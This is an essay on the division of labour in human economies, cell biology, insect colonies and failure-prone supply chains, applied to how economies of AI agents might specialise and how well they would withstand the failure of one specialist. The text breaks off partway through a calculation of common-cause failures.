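# Division of labour among AI agents: how a whole economy of them could specialise, and how well it would withstand failure

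## Division of labour and its limits: Adam Smith to 1992

The division of labour is the splitting of work among people who each do part of it and rely on others for the rest. Economists since the eighteenth century have credited it with much of the growth in human wealth, and it has left almost everyone dependent on strangers. An economy of AI agents (AI models that pursue a task over many steps, using software tools and sometimes other agents) could divide work in the same way, with each kind supplying something the others lack, or each agent could do nearly everything for itself. Which happens depends on how much they would gain by specialising and how hard it would be to move goods and coordinate their work. The answer also matters for safety, because the loss of one specialist can halt many others, and because the position of AI systems depends on whether they need people.

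Specialisation means doing a narrower range of tasks than one needs done, and relying on others for the rest. A dentist who fills teeth all day and buys bread has specialised. Specialisation leads to interdependence, in which specialists cannot keep working without one another's output. A baker and a miller, for example, depend on each other for flour and bread. The opposite is self-sufficiency, which some authors call autarky. A person, system or group is self-sufficient if it can maintain and reproduce itself without outside inputs. A remote farm that grows its own food, makes its own tools and raises its own next generation comes close.

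Dividing work also takes time and effort. Two cooks making one dinner spend part of the evening telling each other what is in the oven, tasting each other's sauce and waiting for the stove. Coordination cost is the general name for what it takes to fit separate pieces of work together by communicating, checking, waiting and keeping aims aligned. Economists call it a transaction cost when the other party is an outsider, such as a plumber whom a household has to find, agree a price with and check up on afterwards.

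### The pin factory

Adam Smith's best-known example of the division of labour is pin-making. The first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), online as Econlib's *Of the Division of Labor*, describes how one man draws out the wire, another straightens it, a third cuts it, a fourth points it, and so on through about eighteen operations. Smith had seen a small, poorly equipped works where ten men shared these operations, some doing two or three each. On a good day they made about twelve pounds of pins, at more than 4,000 pins to the pound, which comes to about 48,000 pins, or 4,800 a man. Smith thought a man working alone, without training in the trade, could not have made twenty pins in a day, and perhaps not even one. The gain was therefore between 240-fold and 4,800-fold.

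Those ratios overstate what division of labour alone achieves. Smith compared a practised team that had some machinery with an untrained man who did not know the machines, so his figures mix the effects of training and equipment with the effect of dividing the work. He probably did not count the eighteen operations himself. An editor's note in Econlib's text of Smith's second chapter, *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, traces the count to the French *Encyclopédie* of 1755.

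His figures for nails show the effect of practice more clearly, because each person makes the whole nail and the workers differ mainly in experience. A smith who could handle a hammer but had never made nails managed two or three hundred bad ones in a day. A smith who made them now and then could seldom pass 800 or 1,000. Boys under twenty who had never done anything else made more than 2,300. Practice raised output roughly tenfold, far less than the gain of hundreds of times in the pin factory.

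Dexterity of this kind was one of Smith's three sources of gain. The second was the time a worker saves by not changing jobs. A country weaver who also keeps a small farm loses part of the day going between the loom and the field, and Smith thought that even under one roof a man "saunters a little" when he turns from one sort of work to another. The third was invention, because people who give their whole attention to one simple operation are likely to find an easier way of doing it. Smith's evidence for this was weaker. He told of a boy, employed to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine, who tied a string to the valve so that the engine would work it and he could go and play, but the editor calls the story largely mythical. Smith also conceded that many improvements came from professional machine-makers, and from "philosophers" whose trade was to observe everything rather than make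 things.

In the same chapter, Smith shows how much people depend on one another's work. A day-labourer's coarse woollen coat required a shepherd, a sorter, a comber, a dyer, a spinner, a weaver and many others, as well as the merchants and sailors who brought the dyes. The shepherd's shears alone required a miner, a furnace-builder, a charcoal-burner and a smith. Smith concluded that the poorest person in a rich country could not have even these plain things without the help of many thousands of people.

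Specialisation does not require people to differ at birth. Smith held that a philosopher and a street porter were probably much alike until the age of six or eight, and that the difference in their talents was more the effect of their occupations than the cause. *Division of Labor as the Result of Phase Transition* (Wu, Di and Yang, 2018) supports this with a simulation in which identical agents had two tasks and each agent's skill at a task grew with the time it had spent on it. Where skill could grow without limit, any learning at all led to complete specialisation. Where skill levelled off, the agents mixed the two tasks until learning passed a threshold, and then split into specialists. The threshold was lower when agents gained from combining their outputs. Without learning, no split appeared, however large the gains from cooperation. Agents that start as identical copies can therefore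 become specialists if they improve with practice.

### The extent of the market

Smith argued that specialisation is limited because a person can live by one trade only if enough customers are within reach. His example, in the chapter online as Econlib's *That the Division of Labour is Limited*, was a nailer in the Scottish Highlands. Making a thousand nails a day for three hundred days, he would produce 300,000 nails a year, but the district could not buy even one day's output in that time, so no one there made nails for a living. Every Highland farmer was butcher, baker and brewer to his own household, and a porter could find steady work only in a large town.

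Smith also saw that the reach of a market depends on the cost of carrying goods. By his figures, a broad-wheeled waggon with two men and eight horses took about six weeks to carry some four tons of goods from London to Edinburgh and bring back as much. A ship with six or eight men carried two hundred tons each way in about the same time. Matching the ship by road would have taken fifty waggons, a hundred men and four hundred horses.

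Smith probably overstated the contrast. William Playfair, who edited his book in 1805, put the load of such a waggon at eight tons, which would halve the number of men and horses needed, though roads had improved in the thirty years between. Even so, transport by road would take at least six times as many men as transport by ship. Playfair's own comparison makes the point better than Smith's. He wrote that, averaged over the voyages out and home, sending goods from London to Calcutta by sea cost the same per hundredweight as sending them from London to Leeds by land.

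When carriage costs that much, only goods with a high price for their weight can be sold far away, and most trades have to rely on local customers. Smith therefore expected industry to subdivide first on coasts and navigable rivers, and only much later inland. He gave the Mediterranean, the Nile and the Ganges as examples.

Smith also noticed that the seasons limit specialisation in farming, however many customers a farm has. Ploughing, sowing and reaping happen in different seasons, so nobody can do just one of them all year, and on most farms the same labourer does them all. He suspected that this was why farming had improved more slowly than manufacturing.

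### Why firms exist

Work can be divided without anyone being in charge of the whole. The owner of the pin factory tells each man in it what to do, but nobody gives orders to both the factory and the works that sells it wire. The two trade at a price. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why both arrangements coexist. He observed that a workman moves from one department to another because someone has ordered him to, although economists of the time often described the economy as a system run by prices alone. He borrowed a description of firms as "islands of conscious power in this ocean of unconscious co-operation".

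Coase argued that prices already coordinate specialists, so he rejected the explanation that firms exist because a complicated division of labour would fall into chaos without them. He sought to explain why an employer's orders replace prices in some places and not in others.

Coase argued that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices, then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. A long contract saves repeated bargaining, but the longer it runs, the less the buyer can specify in advance. Employment avoids this problem with a single open-ended agreement. The worker agrees to follow directions within stated limits in return for pay, and the employer fills in the details later. Coase called the costs avoided "marketing costs"; as Essential Scholars (2023) points out, he did not use the phrase "transaction costs" in 1937. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony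 speech* of 1991, the year he won the economics prize, concluded that firms serve no purpose if transaction costs are zero.

Coase also asked why, if organising work inside a firm saves money, one big firm does not produce everything. He thought that as a firm takes on more transactions, each additional one costs more to organise, and the person in charge makes more mistakes about where people and materials should go. He expected both problems to grow as the work spread over more places, its parts became less alike and prices became more likely to change. A firm therefore expands until one more transaction costs as much to organise inside as it would on the open market or in another firm.

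*The Equilibrium Organization of Labor* uses building maintenance to show when specialists are worth hiring. A building has a steady flow of small problems, which a resident superintendent handles tolerably well. Specialists would do each job better, but bringing in a new person each time is expensive. A landlord hires an electrician for an electrical renovation because the job is large, but does not have enough work to employ one full time. Very large landlords, such as universities, have enough work to employ their own specialists.

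Cheaper communication can make firms larger or smaller. In a footnote, Coase used the example of the telephone, which lowers the cost of both managing people at a distance and dealing with outsiders. Firms grow if the cost of managing falls more than the cost of dealing with outsiders, and shrink if it falls less.

### Coordination costs

Coase's theory concerns who organises the work, not how finely people divide it. On that question, Smith's answer, that the size of the market sets the limit, stood for a long time. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, a chapter first published as a journal article in 1992, argued that this was the wrong limit, or at least the less common one. They used Smith's own example of pin-making. England had several pin factories, and pins were cheap to ship. If only the size of the market limited specialisation,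 the factories should have merged and divided the work more finely.

Their modern example is the paediatrician. A large city has many paediatricians with similar skills, competing for the same patients. Each could learn more by specialising in one childhood disease, and the city has enough patients to support that. But parents often do not know what is wrong with their child, so they would have to visit several specialists, who would then have to consult one another. Most paediatricians therefore stay general, and narrower specialities appear where the knowledge needed is large enough to justify the extra visits and consultation, as with liver disease and cancer.

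Becker and Murphy included more than communication in their coordination costs. Each member of a larger team gets a smaller share of the output and so has more reason to shirk. A specialist whose part is indispensable can threaten to withhold it to extract concessions from the rest. Dividing work into more parts also creates more chances for one to fail or for someone to pass on misleading information. Trust, enforceable contracts and stable laws reduce these costs.

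Their model starts from a good that takes a continuous range of tasks to make, every one of them necessary, and from workers who are identical at the outset. A team of $n$ workers splits the tasks evenly, so that each covers a share $1/n$ and can give each task $n$ times as much time as a person who does everything alone. Some of that time goes on learning the task and the rest on doing it, and the learning makes every working hour more productive. With the best split between the two, gross output per worker is

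$$B = A H^{\gamma} n^{\theta}$$

Here $H$ is the stock of general knowledge, $\gamma$ is the strength of its effect, $A$ is technology, and $\theta$ measures how much a worker's productivity at a task rises with the time spent learning it. As long as $\theta$ is above zero, a bigger team always produces more per head. If nothing offset that gain, everyone in the market would belong to one team, and the division of labour would be limited only by the size of the market, as Smith argued.

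Becker and Murphy then subtract a coordination cost per worker, which also rises with $n$:

$$y = B(H,n) - C(n)$$

Net output per worker, $y$, is highest at the team size where one more specialist adds as much to cost as to benefit. If the market has too few people to reach that size, the size of the market limits the team; otherwise coordination cost does. A team can include more than one company. For example, a company that supplies car doors to General Motors belongs to the team that makes the car, so $n$ counts specialists on both sides of Coase's boundary between firm and market.

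For the part of their paper on growth, Becker and Murphy gave the cost the form $\lambda n^{\beta}$, with $\beta$ larger than $\theta$. Some invented round numbers show how the trade-off behaves. Set $AH^{\gamma} = 10$, $\theta = 1/2$ and $\beta = 1$, and write $c$ for $\lambda$:

$$y = 10\sqrt{n} - cn$$

Adding one specialist raises the benefit by about $5/\sqrt{n}$ and the cost by $c$. The two are equal when $\sqrt{n} = 5/c$, so the best team size is $n = 25/c^2$, and net output per worker is then $25/c$. Cutting $c$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the best team size from 25 people to 2,500, and net output per worker from 25 to 250.

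| Team size | Gross output per worker | Net output if c = 1 | Net output if c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 47.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| 2,500 | 500 | −2,000 | 250 |

At $c = 1$, a town of a hundred workers does best with four teams of 25, which gives it four people in every speciality, like the city with its many paediatricians. A single team of a hundred would use up its whole output on coordination. At $c = 0.1$, the ideal team has 2,500 members, so all hundred workers join one team and the size of the market limits how far they can specialise. Smith's limit and Becker and Murphy's are two cases of one formula, and Smith's applies more often as coordination gets easier.

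Coordination takes half of gross output at both optimal team sizes, 25 out of 50 in the first case and 250 out of 500 in the second. Lowering $c$ does not reduce this share, because teams grow until coordination takes half of output again. The hundredfold increase in team size, however, depends on the exponents. A cost of $cn$ per worker would be expected if everybody had to keep in touch with everybody else. If the cost per worker rose with the square of team size instead, the same tenfold cut in $c$ would make the optimal team less than five times as large and would little more than double net output.

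More knowledge also leads to finer division in this model, because a larger $H$ raises the return on every extra specialist. Becker and Murphy used this to explain why specialisation has grown with economic development. Probably no more than 15 per cent of American physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 per cent when they wrote. Smith's explanation would be that cheaper transport enlarged markets. Becker and Murphy agreed that larger markets had contributed, but thought the growth of knowledge and the fall in coordination costs were "by far" the more fundamental.

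They illustrated that ranking but did not test it. They admitted that a defender of Smith could reinterpret their cases by saying that apparently similar specialists differ in quality or serve separate local markets, and that they could reinterpret Smith's cases in turn. Cities support more trades than villages, for instance, but specialists in a city live closer together as well as having more customers. Their theory also implies that workers in centrally planned economies should have specialised less, but they reported having no systematic evidence on this. The argument about duplicates is harder to dispute, because where many people in one market offer the same skill, a shortage of customers cannot be the main thing keeping them from dividing it further.

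### Why people specialise

In Becker and Murphy's model, the whole benefit of a larger team comes from learning. People have limited time to learn, and their limited capacities make it increasingly hard to add to what they know. Their skills also can't be copied, so a hospital that wants a second surgeon needs someone else who has learned surgery. In Becker and Murphy's model of schooling, each generation spends its youth acquiring skills from teachers, and learns less when there are fewer teachers per student.

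Slow communication both encourages specialisation and limits it. A doctor can give a patient a diagnosis much faster than she can pass on the training behind it, so people trade results and keep their skills. But *A Model of the Babbage Firm* (Gans, 2025) summarises an account by the economist Luis Garicano in which a worker can find out whether a colleague knows the answer only by asking, which takes time away from production. In that account, production workers learn the routine problems and refer the exceptional ones upwards to specialists.

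Skilled people are also scarce and expensive. Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century mathematician, argued that dividing work lets an employer buy exactly the skill that each step requires. His example, which Gans revives, was the production of mathematical tables under the Frenchman de Prony. One group chose the formulae, seven or eight capable mathematicians turned them into numbers, and sixty to eighty other people only added and subtracted. Nine-tenths of this last group knew no other arithmetic, and Babbage reported that they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more.

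This result depends on learning. Becker and Murphy noted that if $B$ did not rise with $n$ but coordination costs remained, the efficient team would have one member. A worker who could copy a colleague's skill as easily as a file would be close to that case, but might still have reason to specialise if changing tasks wasted time, as it did for Smith's weaver, or if carrying every skill at once took a lot of resources.

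## How cells and insects specialise: biology since 1995

Nearly every cell in a human body carries the same full set of genes. A liver cell has the instructions for a nerve cell's work but specialises anyway, so the division of labour must have some benefit other than making up for scarce knowledge. Insect colonies also need explaining, because they divide their work with nobody in charge.

### Units that became parts

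Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995), in *The major evolutionary transitions*, saw no theoretical reason why living things should grow more complex over time. They suggested that where complexity did increase, the cause may have been a series of steps that changed how organisms store and transmit information. In many of these steps, units that had reproduced alone could now reproduce only as parts of something larger. Separate genes joined into genomes. A bacterium began living inside another microbe and became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell's energy. Single cells gave rise to animals and plants, and some solitary insects gave rise to colonies.

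In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) narrowed the original list to steps that produced a new kind of organism, which excluded events such as the origin of the genetic code. They set two requirements for these steps. The parts must be unable to reproduce outside the whole, and conflict among them must be slight enough for the whole to behave as one organism. A honeybee colony meets both requirements. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* meets neither, because its cells can live alone for many generations and gather into a body only when conditions are harsh. Members of a *Melipona* bee colony depend on one another but are still in conflict, because between 5 and 14 per cent of them compete to become queens, which wastes labour.

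West and colleagues judged that human societies, like the slime mould, fail on both counts. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, kept societies with language on the list of major transitions because large numbers of non-relatives in them cooperate through a negotiated division of labour. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. People depend heavily on one another's work, as in Smith's example of the woollen coat, but an economy does not reproduce as a unit, as a bee colony does.

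The evolutionary biologist David Queller divided the major evolutionary transitions into fraternal and egalitarian ones. In fraternal transitions, relatives stay together, as when the daughters of a dividing cell stick to one another and become an animal. In egalitarian transitions, unrelated partners unite, as the mitochondrion's ancestor did with its host. Relatives start out alike, so they gain first from being a larger group and only later from dividing the work, whereas unrelated partners have different abilities from the start. Fewell and Bronstein (2025), in *Mutualism and division of labour*, add that partners from different species often differ far more in body and physiology than members of one social group do, except for the difference between breeders and helpers.

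Trade among people looks more like the egalitarian kind. *Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour* (2025) makes this comparison because human specialists are mostly not close kin, yet can no longer do without one another.

### The two-cell case

A model with two cells can show when specialising increases fitness. Each cell divides one unit of effort between reproduction and survival, and an effort of $e$ at either task yields $e^a$. The pair's fitness, $W$, is its total reproduction multiplied by its total survival, because a group that does poorly at either task leaves few descendants, even if it does well at the other.

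If both cells are generalists, each puts half its effort into each task. Total reproduction is $2 \times (1/2)^a$, or $2^{1-a}$, and total survival is the same, so

$$W_{\text{generalists}} = 2^{1-a} \times 2^{1-a} = 4^{1-a}$$

If one cell only reproduces and the other only keeps the pair alive, each total is 1:

$$W_{\text{specialists}} = 1 \times 1 = 1$$

The specialists win only if returns accelerate ($a > 1$), meaning that doubling the effort on a task more than doubles the result. At $a = 2$ the generalists score 1/4. At $a = 1$ the two pairs tie, and at $a = 1/2$, where returns diminish, the generalists score 2. Becker and Murphy's workers gained from learning, but cells need some other source of accelerating returns.

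The example simplifies a model by Michod (2006), in *The group covariance effect and fitness trade-offs during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, who multiplied averages instead of totals. That divides both scores by four and leaves the comparison unchanged. His version also shows where the gain comes from. If $v$ is a cell's contribution to survival and $b$ its contribution to reproduction, with bars for averages, then

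$$W = \bar{v}\,\bar{b} = \overline{vb} - \mathrm{Cov}(v,b)$$

The term $\overline{vb}$ is the average fitness the cells would have on their own. It is zero for the two specialists, because one cannot reproduce and the other puts nothing into survival. But one is high in $v$ and the other in $b$, so the covariance is −1/4 and the pair's fitness is 1/4.

Michod also simulated 10,000 cells in groups of six, with accelerating returns. After 100 generations the cells had become complete specialists. Cells living alone stayed generalists and reached about half the fitness that groups could reach by specialising. But the grouped cells lost their self-sufficiency, and their individual fitness fell almost to zero.

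### Reproductive cells and body cells

Michod's example is the volvocine green algae, which range from single cells to hollow spheres of many thousands. Their cells swim by beating whip-like flagella, and a colony that stops swimming sinks. In *Evolution of Individuality During the Transition from Unicellular to Multicellular Life*, Michod (2007) explains why a cell struggles to swim and reproduce at the same time. Because its wall is rigid, the cell can't keep its flagella anchored while it divides. A flagellum can keep beating without its anchor for up to five divisions, which is enough to make 32 cells. Colonies of more than 32 cells need some cells to swim while others divide.

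Reproduction also requires more initial growth in larger colonies. In most of these species, a reproductive cell grows first and then divides many times in quick succession, with little or no growth in between. To divide $d$ times, it must begin at least $2^d$ times as large as its daughters, so ten rounds of division require a cell about a thousand times their size. A cell that gives up reproduction does not need this growth and can put all its effort into swimming. Returns therefore accelerate in large colonies, although they did not in small ones.

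The species fit that account. Colonies of 8 to 32 cells have only one kind of cell. In *Pleodorina*, with 64 to 128 cells, some cells specialise in swimming, and in one species these make up 30 to 50 per cent of the colony. *Volvox* colonies have 500 to 50,000 cells and divide them fully into reproductive cells (germ cells) and body cells (soma). *Volvox carteri* has about 2,000 body cells and at most 16 reproductive ones. Relatedness cannot explain the difference, because in all these species a colony grows from a single cell.

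In a mutant of the alga *Volvox carteri*, body cells regain the reproductive function they had given up. The gene *regA* normally stops these cells from growing and dividing. When it fails, the cells swim for about a day, then absorb their flagella and reproduce. Cristian Solari and colleagues, whose work Michod reports, filmed colonies to measure their swimming force. Each swimming cell contributed $4.9 \times 10^{-8}$ dynes in the mutant and $8.0 \times 10^{-8}$ in normal colonies, so the mutant cells produced 39 per cent less force while still preparing to reproduce. The mutant strain may have differed from normal algae in other genes too, so *regA* might not account for the whole loss.

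The single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas* has a gene related to *regA*. Michod and Aurora Nedelcu proposed that such a gene originally held back reproduction when conditions were poor, and that *Volvox* evolved to turn it on in only some cells. The same instructions can therefore produce either a generalist that changes jobs over time or a group of specialists that do different jobs at once.

In the laboratory, *Chlamydomonas* has also evolved the conditions for specialisation. *The evolution of convex trade-offs enables the transition towards multicellularity* (2021) describes ten genetically uniform lines that lived alongside rotifers, tiny animals that eat *Chlamydomonas*. Within 500 generations, the lines had evolved to grow in groups, and their trade-off between survival and reproduction had become accelerating, which favours specialists.

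### Who shares with whom

Cells can sometimes specialise without accelerating returns. In *Topological constraints in early multicellularity favor reproductive division of labor*, Yanni, Jacobeen and colleagues (2020) changed one assumption of the earlier models. In their model, a cell can share what keeps other cells alive, but not its ability to reproduce.

They placed four cells in a ring. Each cell keeps a third of its survival output and passes a third to each neighbour. With $a = 1$, four generalists score 1 in total. If survival cells and reproductive cells alternate, each reproductive cell receives a third of a unit from each neighbour, and the group scores $2 \times 2/3 = 4/3$. Even at $a = 0.9$, where returns diminish, the specialists score 1.33 and the generalists 1.15.

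The ring helps because it directs more of the survival cells' output to cells that can reproduce. If all four cells shared equally with one another, half of that output would stay with the survival cells, and at $a = 1$ the specialists would only tie. In the ring, only a third stays with them. A sparse network can therefore favour specialists more than a fully connected one, if its links run between complementary types.

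That proviso matters because when Cooper, Frost and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*, reran models of this sort with cells that took up their roles at random, specialising paid only if $a$ exceeded 1. A mechanism for assigning roles would have had to evolve before the division of labour or along with it. Cooper and colleagues also found that division of labour can evolve whatever the shape of the returns if the members of a group differ from the start. They expect this route to be common between species and less important among identical cells.

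### How ants divide tasks

An ant queen lays eggs but does not give orders. Taborsky, Fewell and colleagues (2025), in *Division of labour as key driver of social evolution*, describe how specialisation can emerge from workers' encounters with one another and with the work. Much of the theory relies on response thresholds. A worker's threshold is the level of need at which it starts on a task, and workers differ in their thresholds. In a common version of the model, a worker with threshold $T$ takes up a task with probability

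$$P = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + T^2}$$

where $s$ is the strength of the signs that the task needs doing, such as the number of hungry larvae.

Suppose that some workers have a threshold of 1 for feeding larvae and the rest have a threshold of 5. When $s$ is 1, the sensitive workers respond half the time and the others about 4 per cent of the time. The sensitive workers therefore do nearly all the feeding, which keeps $s$ low. If they die, the larvae go hungry and $s$ rises. Once it reaches 5, the remaining workers respond half the time, so they take over the feeding even though none of them knows that the others have died.

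The entomologist E. O. Wilson saw a switch of this kind in experiments he published in 1984. Ants of the genus *Pheidole* have small workers, which do most of the nursing, and large-headed ones, which usually defend the nest or mill seeds. When Wilson reduced the number of small workers until the large ones outnumbered them, the large ones took up nursing within about an hour.

Genes can make thresholds differ between workers. Thresholds can also fall with experience, so a worker that happens to do a task becomes more likely to do it again. Genetically identical clonal raider ants still divide their work, much as the identical agents in Wu and colleagues' simulation did. But practice does not necessarily make an ant better at its task. In a 2008 study cited by Taborsky and colleagues, Anna Dornhaus found that specialists in one ant species were no more efficient than other workers. Colonies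 may instead gain from having workers switch tasks less often, as Smith's weaver would have.

Larger colonies can support more specialists, much as Adam Smith argued that a larger market allows more division of labour. In a small group, chance changes in the workforce or in the work to be done leave some tasks without enough workers, so members have to switch tasks more often. Observations and experiments both support the link between size and specialisation. Bell-Roberts and colleagues compared 794 ant species in 2024 and concluded that larger colony size had favoured the evolution of more kinds of worker.

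Colonies also keep spare capacity, as many social insect workers spend much of their time idle. Taborsky and colleagues summarise simulations by Ito and Higginson in which natural selection could favour this redundancy. Workers that are not needed on an ordinary day are available when demand rises or nestmates die.

Some specialists cannot switch roles. In the higher termites, queens can no longer rear their own young and workers can no longer reproduce, so neither can replace the other, however low its threshold for responding to a task.

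### The Black Queen hypothesis

Microbes can become dependent in this way without forming a body or a colony. Morris, Lenski and Zinser proposed the Black Queen hypothesis in 2012 to explain how. It is named after the queen of spades, which players of the card game Hearts usually try not to end up holding. Some functions use up a microbe's resources and unavoidably benefit its neighbours. A microbe that loses the gene for such a function saves those resources and still receives the benefit from others, so it grows faster than the microbes that provide it, and its descendants spread. The advantage lasts until so few providers remain that the benefit runs short.

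Their chief example was *Prochlorococcus*, a photosynthetic bacterium abundant in the ocean. It lacks the enzyme catalase, which breaks down toxic hydrogen peroxide, and survives because other microbes remove the peroxide from the surrounding water. Losing a gene for a function that others provide benefits a microbe immediately, but it cannot easily become self-sufficient again, because a deleted gene seldom returns. The microbes that provide the function need not benefit from the arrangement.

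Chance can have the same effect. West and colleagues note that microbes living inside a host often have small asexual populations, which can lose mildly useful genes by accident. The host may then take over the missing function, or lose functions of its own. Some *Acropora* corals can no longer make the amino acid cysteine and obtain it from their partners. Some worms rely on resident bacteria to process their waste. When West and colleagues wrote, almost no one had studied why particular abilities disappear, so it is often unclear whether a dependence arose by chance or because losing the function was beneficial.

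### What holds the parts together

A worker bee that raises the queen's young instead of her own can still pass on her genes, because relatives carry copies of them. Hamilton's rule states when this pays. Helping spreads if

$$rB > C$$

where $B$ is the benefit to the recipient, $C$ is the cost to the helper and $r$ is their relatedness. Between identical cells $r$ is 1, so any help that does more good than harm is worth giving. Between full siblings it is 1/2, but a parent's relatedness to its own offspring is also 1/2. An insect whose mother mates with one male for life therefore does as well by raising a sibling as by raising a child.

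The evolutionary record supports the importance of kinship. According to West and colleagues, permanently multicellular life evolved only where daughter cells stayed together after dividing, and the most committed insect societies evolved only where the founding female mated once or reproduced asexually. Cells that gather from different places form only temporary bodies. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (2014) reported a comparable effect in simulated organisms, where even a little migration between groups substantially reduced specialisation.

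Policing can maintain cooperation when group members are not fully related. Male bees hatch from unfertilised eggs, so a honeybee worker can produce sons without mating, but other workers destroy these eggs. A honeybee queen mates with many males, so most workers are half-sisters, and a worker shares fewer genes with a half-sister's son (1/8) than with the queen's son (1/4). Policing also occurs between unrelated partners. Legumes send more resources to root bacteria that supply more nitrogen, and some squid expel symbiotic bacteria that fail to produce light.

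Biologists disagree about how much policing matters. West and colleagues think it did little to bring about most transitions among relatives, since those groups had hardly any conflict to suppress. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, agrees that the first multicellular bodies were free of conflict, but argues that the first insect colonies were not and that growing bodies faced a new threat from mutant cells.

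Specialised cells also need a way to get supplies. Oxygen diffuses across a hundredth of a millimetre of water in a few hundredths of a second, but the time rises with the square of the distance, so a centimetre takes several hours. A small cluster of cells can live on diffusion. In *Volvox*, the flagella that move the colony also stir the water, which brings in nutrients and removes waste faster than diffusion would. In large animals, the heart and blood vessels circulate supplies, so a specialised cell can live far from its suppliers, as ships allowed specialised trades to do in Smith's account.

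### Cancer

Cancer is the characteristic way in which cooperation among a body's cells breaks down. A cell acquires mutations that let it keep dividing when signals from its surroundings would normally stop it. Its descendants compete with other cells for space and nutrients, and the lineages that divide fastest or best evade the body's defences become more common, so natural selection among the cells harms the body. The *regA* mutants resemble a mild case, in which cells return to reproducing and the colony swims less well.

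A cancer cell thrives by drawing supplies from the same circulation that keeps normal cells alive. This differs from a failure in which one specialist stops working and the others run short. The danger also grows with the size of the body, since more cell divisions give more opportunities for a harmful mutation.

The body's defences, according to Michod, include the immune system, the programmed death of cells on a signal from their neighbours, and the early separation of reproductive cells from the rest. Starting each generation from a single cell also helps, because the new body's cells begin genetically identical. Most cancers die with their host, but Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes a few that spread between dogs, between Tasmanian devils and between shellfish and have evolved for many generations as lineages of their own.

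### Cells, colonies, economies and AI agents

Human economies have no close equivalent of shared genes, and rely on contracts, norms and the freedom to deal with someone else. Diehl and Preisendörfer (2025), in *Inefficiencies in the division of labour in human societies*, note that firms often buy a necessary input from several suppliers, even when one is cheapest, to avoid depending on a single supplier. AI agents combine features of all these systems, which limits any single analogy, including the comparison with cells in Beren Millidge's 2026 forecast.

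| | Cells in a body | Insect colonies | Human economies | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | Identical apart from mutations | Usually close family | Mostly unrelated | Identical if copies of one base model; otherwise varied |
| Transport | Diffusion and circulation | Workers carry food | Vehicles, ships and pipes | Networks for data; ordinary freight for hardware |
| Communication | Chemical and electrical signals | Scent, touch and movement | Language and prices | Text, code and shared files |
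| Ability to switch tasks | Usually slight | Often good among workers | Possible, but retraining is slow | Probably high for general models |
| Selection on the whole | Strong | Strong in the most integrated colonies | Weak | Weak or absent so far |

The AI entries on transport and communication describe how existing software works, and copies of a base model do start out identical. The claim that those copies would cooperate as cells do is an inference. Cells cooperate because evolution favoured genes that helped copies of themselves, but two identical agents with different instructions may have no such common interest. The entry on switching is also an inference, based on the range of tasks one general model can do, and it may not hold for models that developers have trained narrowly or shrunk to save computing power.

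The entry on selection extends an argument by Rainey. He describes current AI systems as persisting without descent, meaning that developers retrain and update them and improvements carry over into the next version, but the systems do not reproduce by themselves. Groups of agents have therefore not gone through the long competition between whole groups that shaped bodies and colonies. Developers could imitate part of it by training teams of agents on their joint results and keeping the teams that did best. Without such selection, agents could come to depend on each other as much as the cells of a body do, but lack a body's defences against members that work for themselves.

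## How networks of specialists fail: 1993 to 2026

Specialists can fail one another unintentionally. When a supplier falls ill, ships the wrong part or goes bankrupt, the people who relied on it have to stop work too. How far the trouble spreads depends mostly on how easily they can replace the supplier and whether the possible replacements are in trouble at the same time.

### One faulty part

The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production in which any task can spoil the whole product in this way. If we leave out capital, expected output is

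$$E(y) = nB \times q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, with one worker on each, and $B$ is output per worker when nothing goes wrong. Each $q$ is the expected share of the product's value that a worker preserves. A worker with a $q$ of 0.95 might ruin one product in twenty, or take 5 per cent off the value of every one. In this model, extra workers do not make up for poor work, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one.

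Because the terms multiply, small error rates add up quickly. If a product requires 100 tasks and each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Nearly two products in three fail, although every worker is right 99 times in 100.

Kremer did not blame the division of labour for this, because he saw no reason why mistakes should become more common if one worker puts on the bolt and another the nut. In his model $n$ counts the things that can go wrong, so a car has a higher $n$ than a bicycle however many people build it. Becker and Murphy, by contrast, counted misleading information passed between specialists among the costs of dividing work. If each of the 99 handovers between 100 specialists also went wrong once in a thousand times, the chance of success would fall from 37 to about 33 per cent. Most of the risk in this example would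 still come from the complexity of the product.

A bottleneck also does damage outside its own task. If $q$ halves in two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting, output falls by 75 per cent. The reward for doing any of the other tasks better falls by the same proportion, because careful work is worth less when someone else is likely to spoil the product. Workers in the other trades then have less reason to train. Kremer used this to help explain why small differences in skill could go with very large differences in income between countries.

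A firm with unreliable suppliers can try to become more self-sufficient. When McDonald's could not buy good enough beef in Russia and was not allowed to import it, the company arranged its own production. But as Kremer pointed out, this lengthens the firm's own chain of production, and a breakdown at any step can stop the firm.

### Backups that fail together

Redundancy means having more than one supplier or component able to do a needed task. Give each of the 100 tasks a second supplier, equally reliable, and let the task succeed if either one delivers. If the two fail independently, both fail only once in 10,000 times ($0.01 \times 0.01$), and the chance that the whole product succeeds is

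$$(1 - 0.01^2)^{100} = 0.9999^{100} \approx 0.99$$

Doubling the suppliers has raised success from 37 to 99 per cent.

Now suppose that a tenth of each supplier's failures have a cause that stops both suppliers at once, such as a power cut or a flaw in a part they both buy. This is a common-cause failure, the failure of several components at once because they share a flaw or a supplier. Each supplier still fails 1 per cent of the time, but that now consists of 0.1 per cent shared failures and 0.9 per cent independent ones. A task fails if the shared cause strikes or if both suppliers happen to fail separately:

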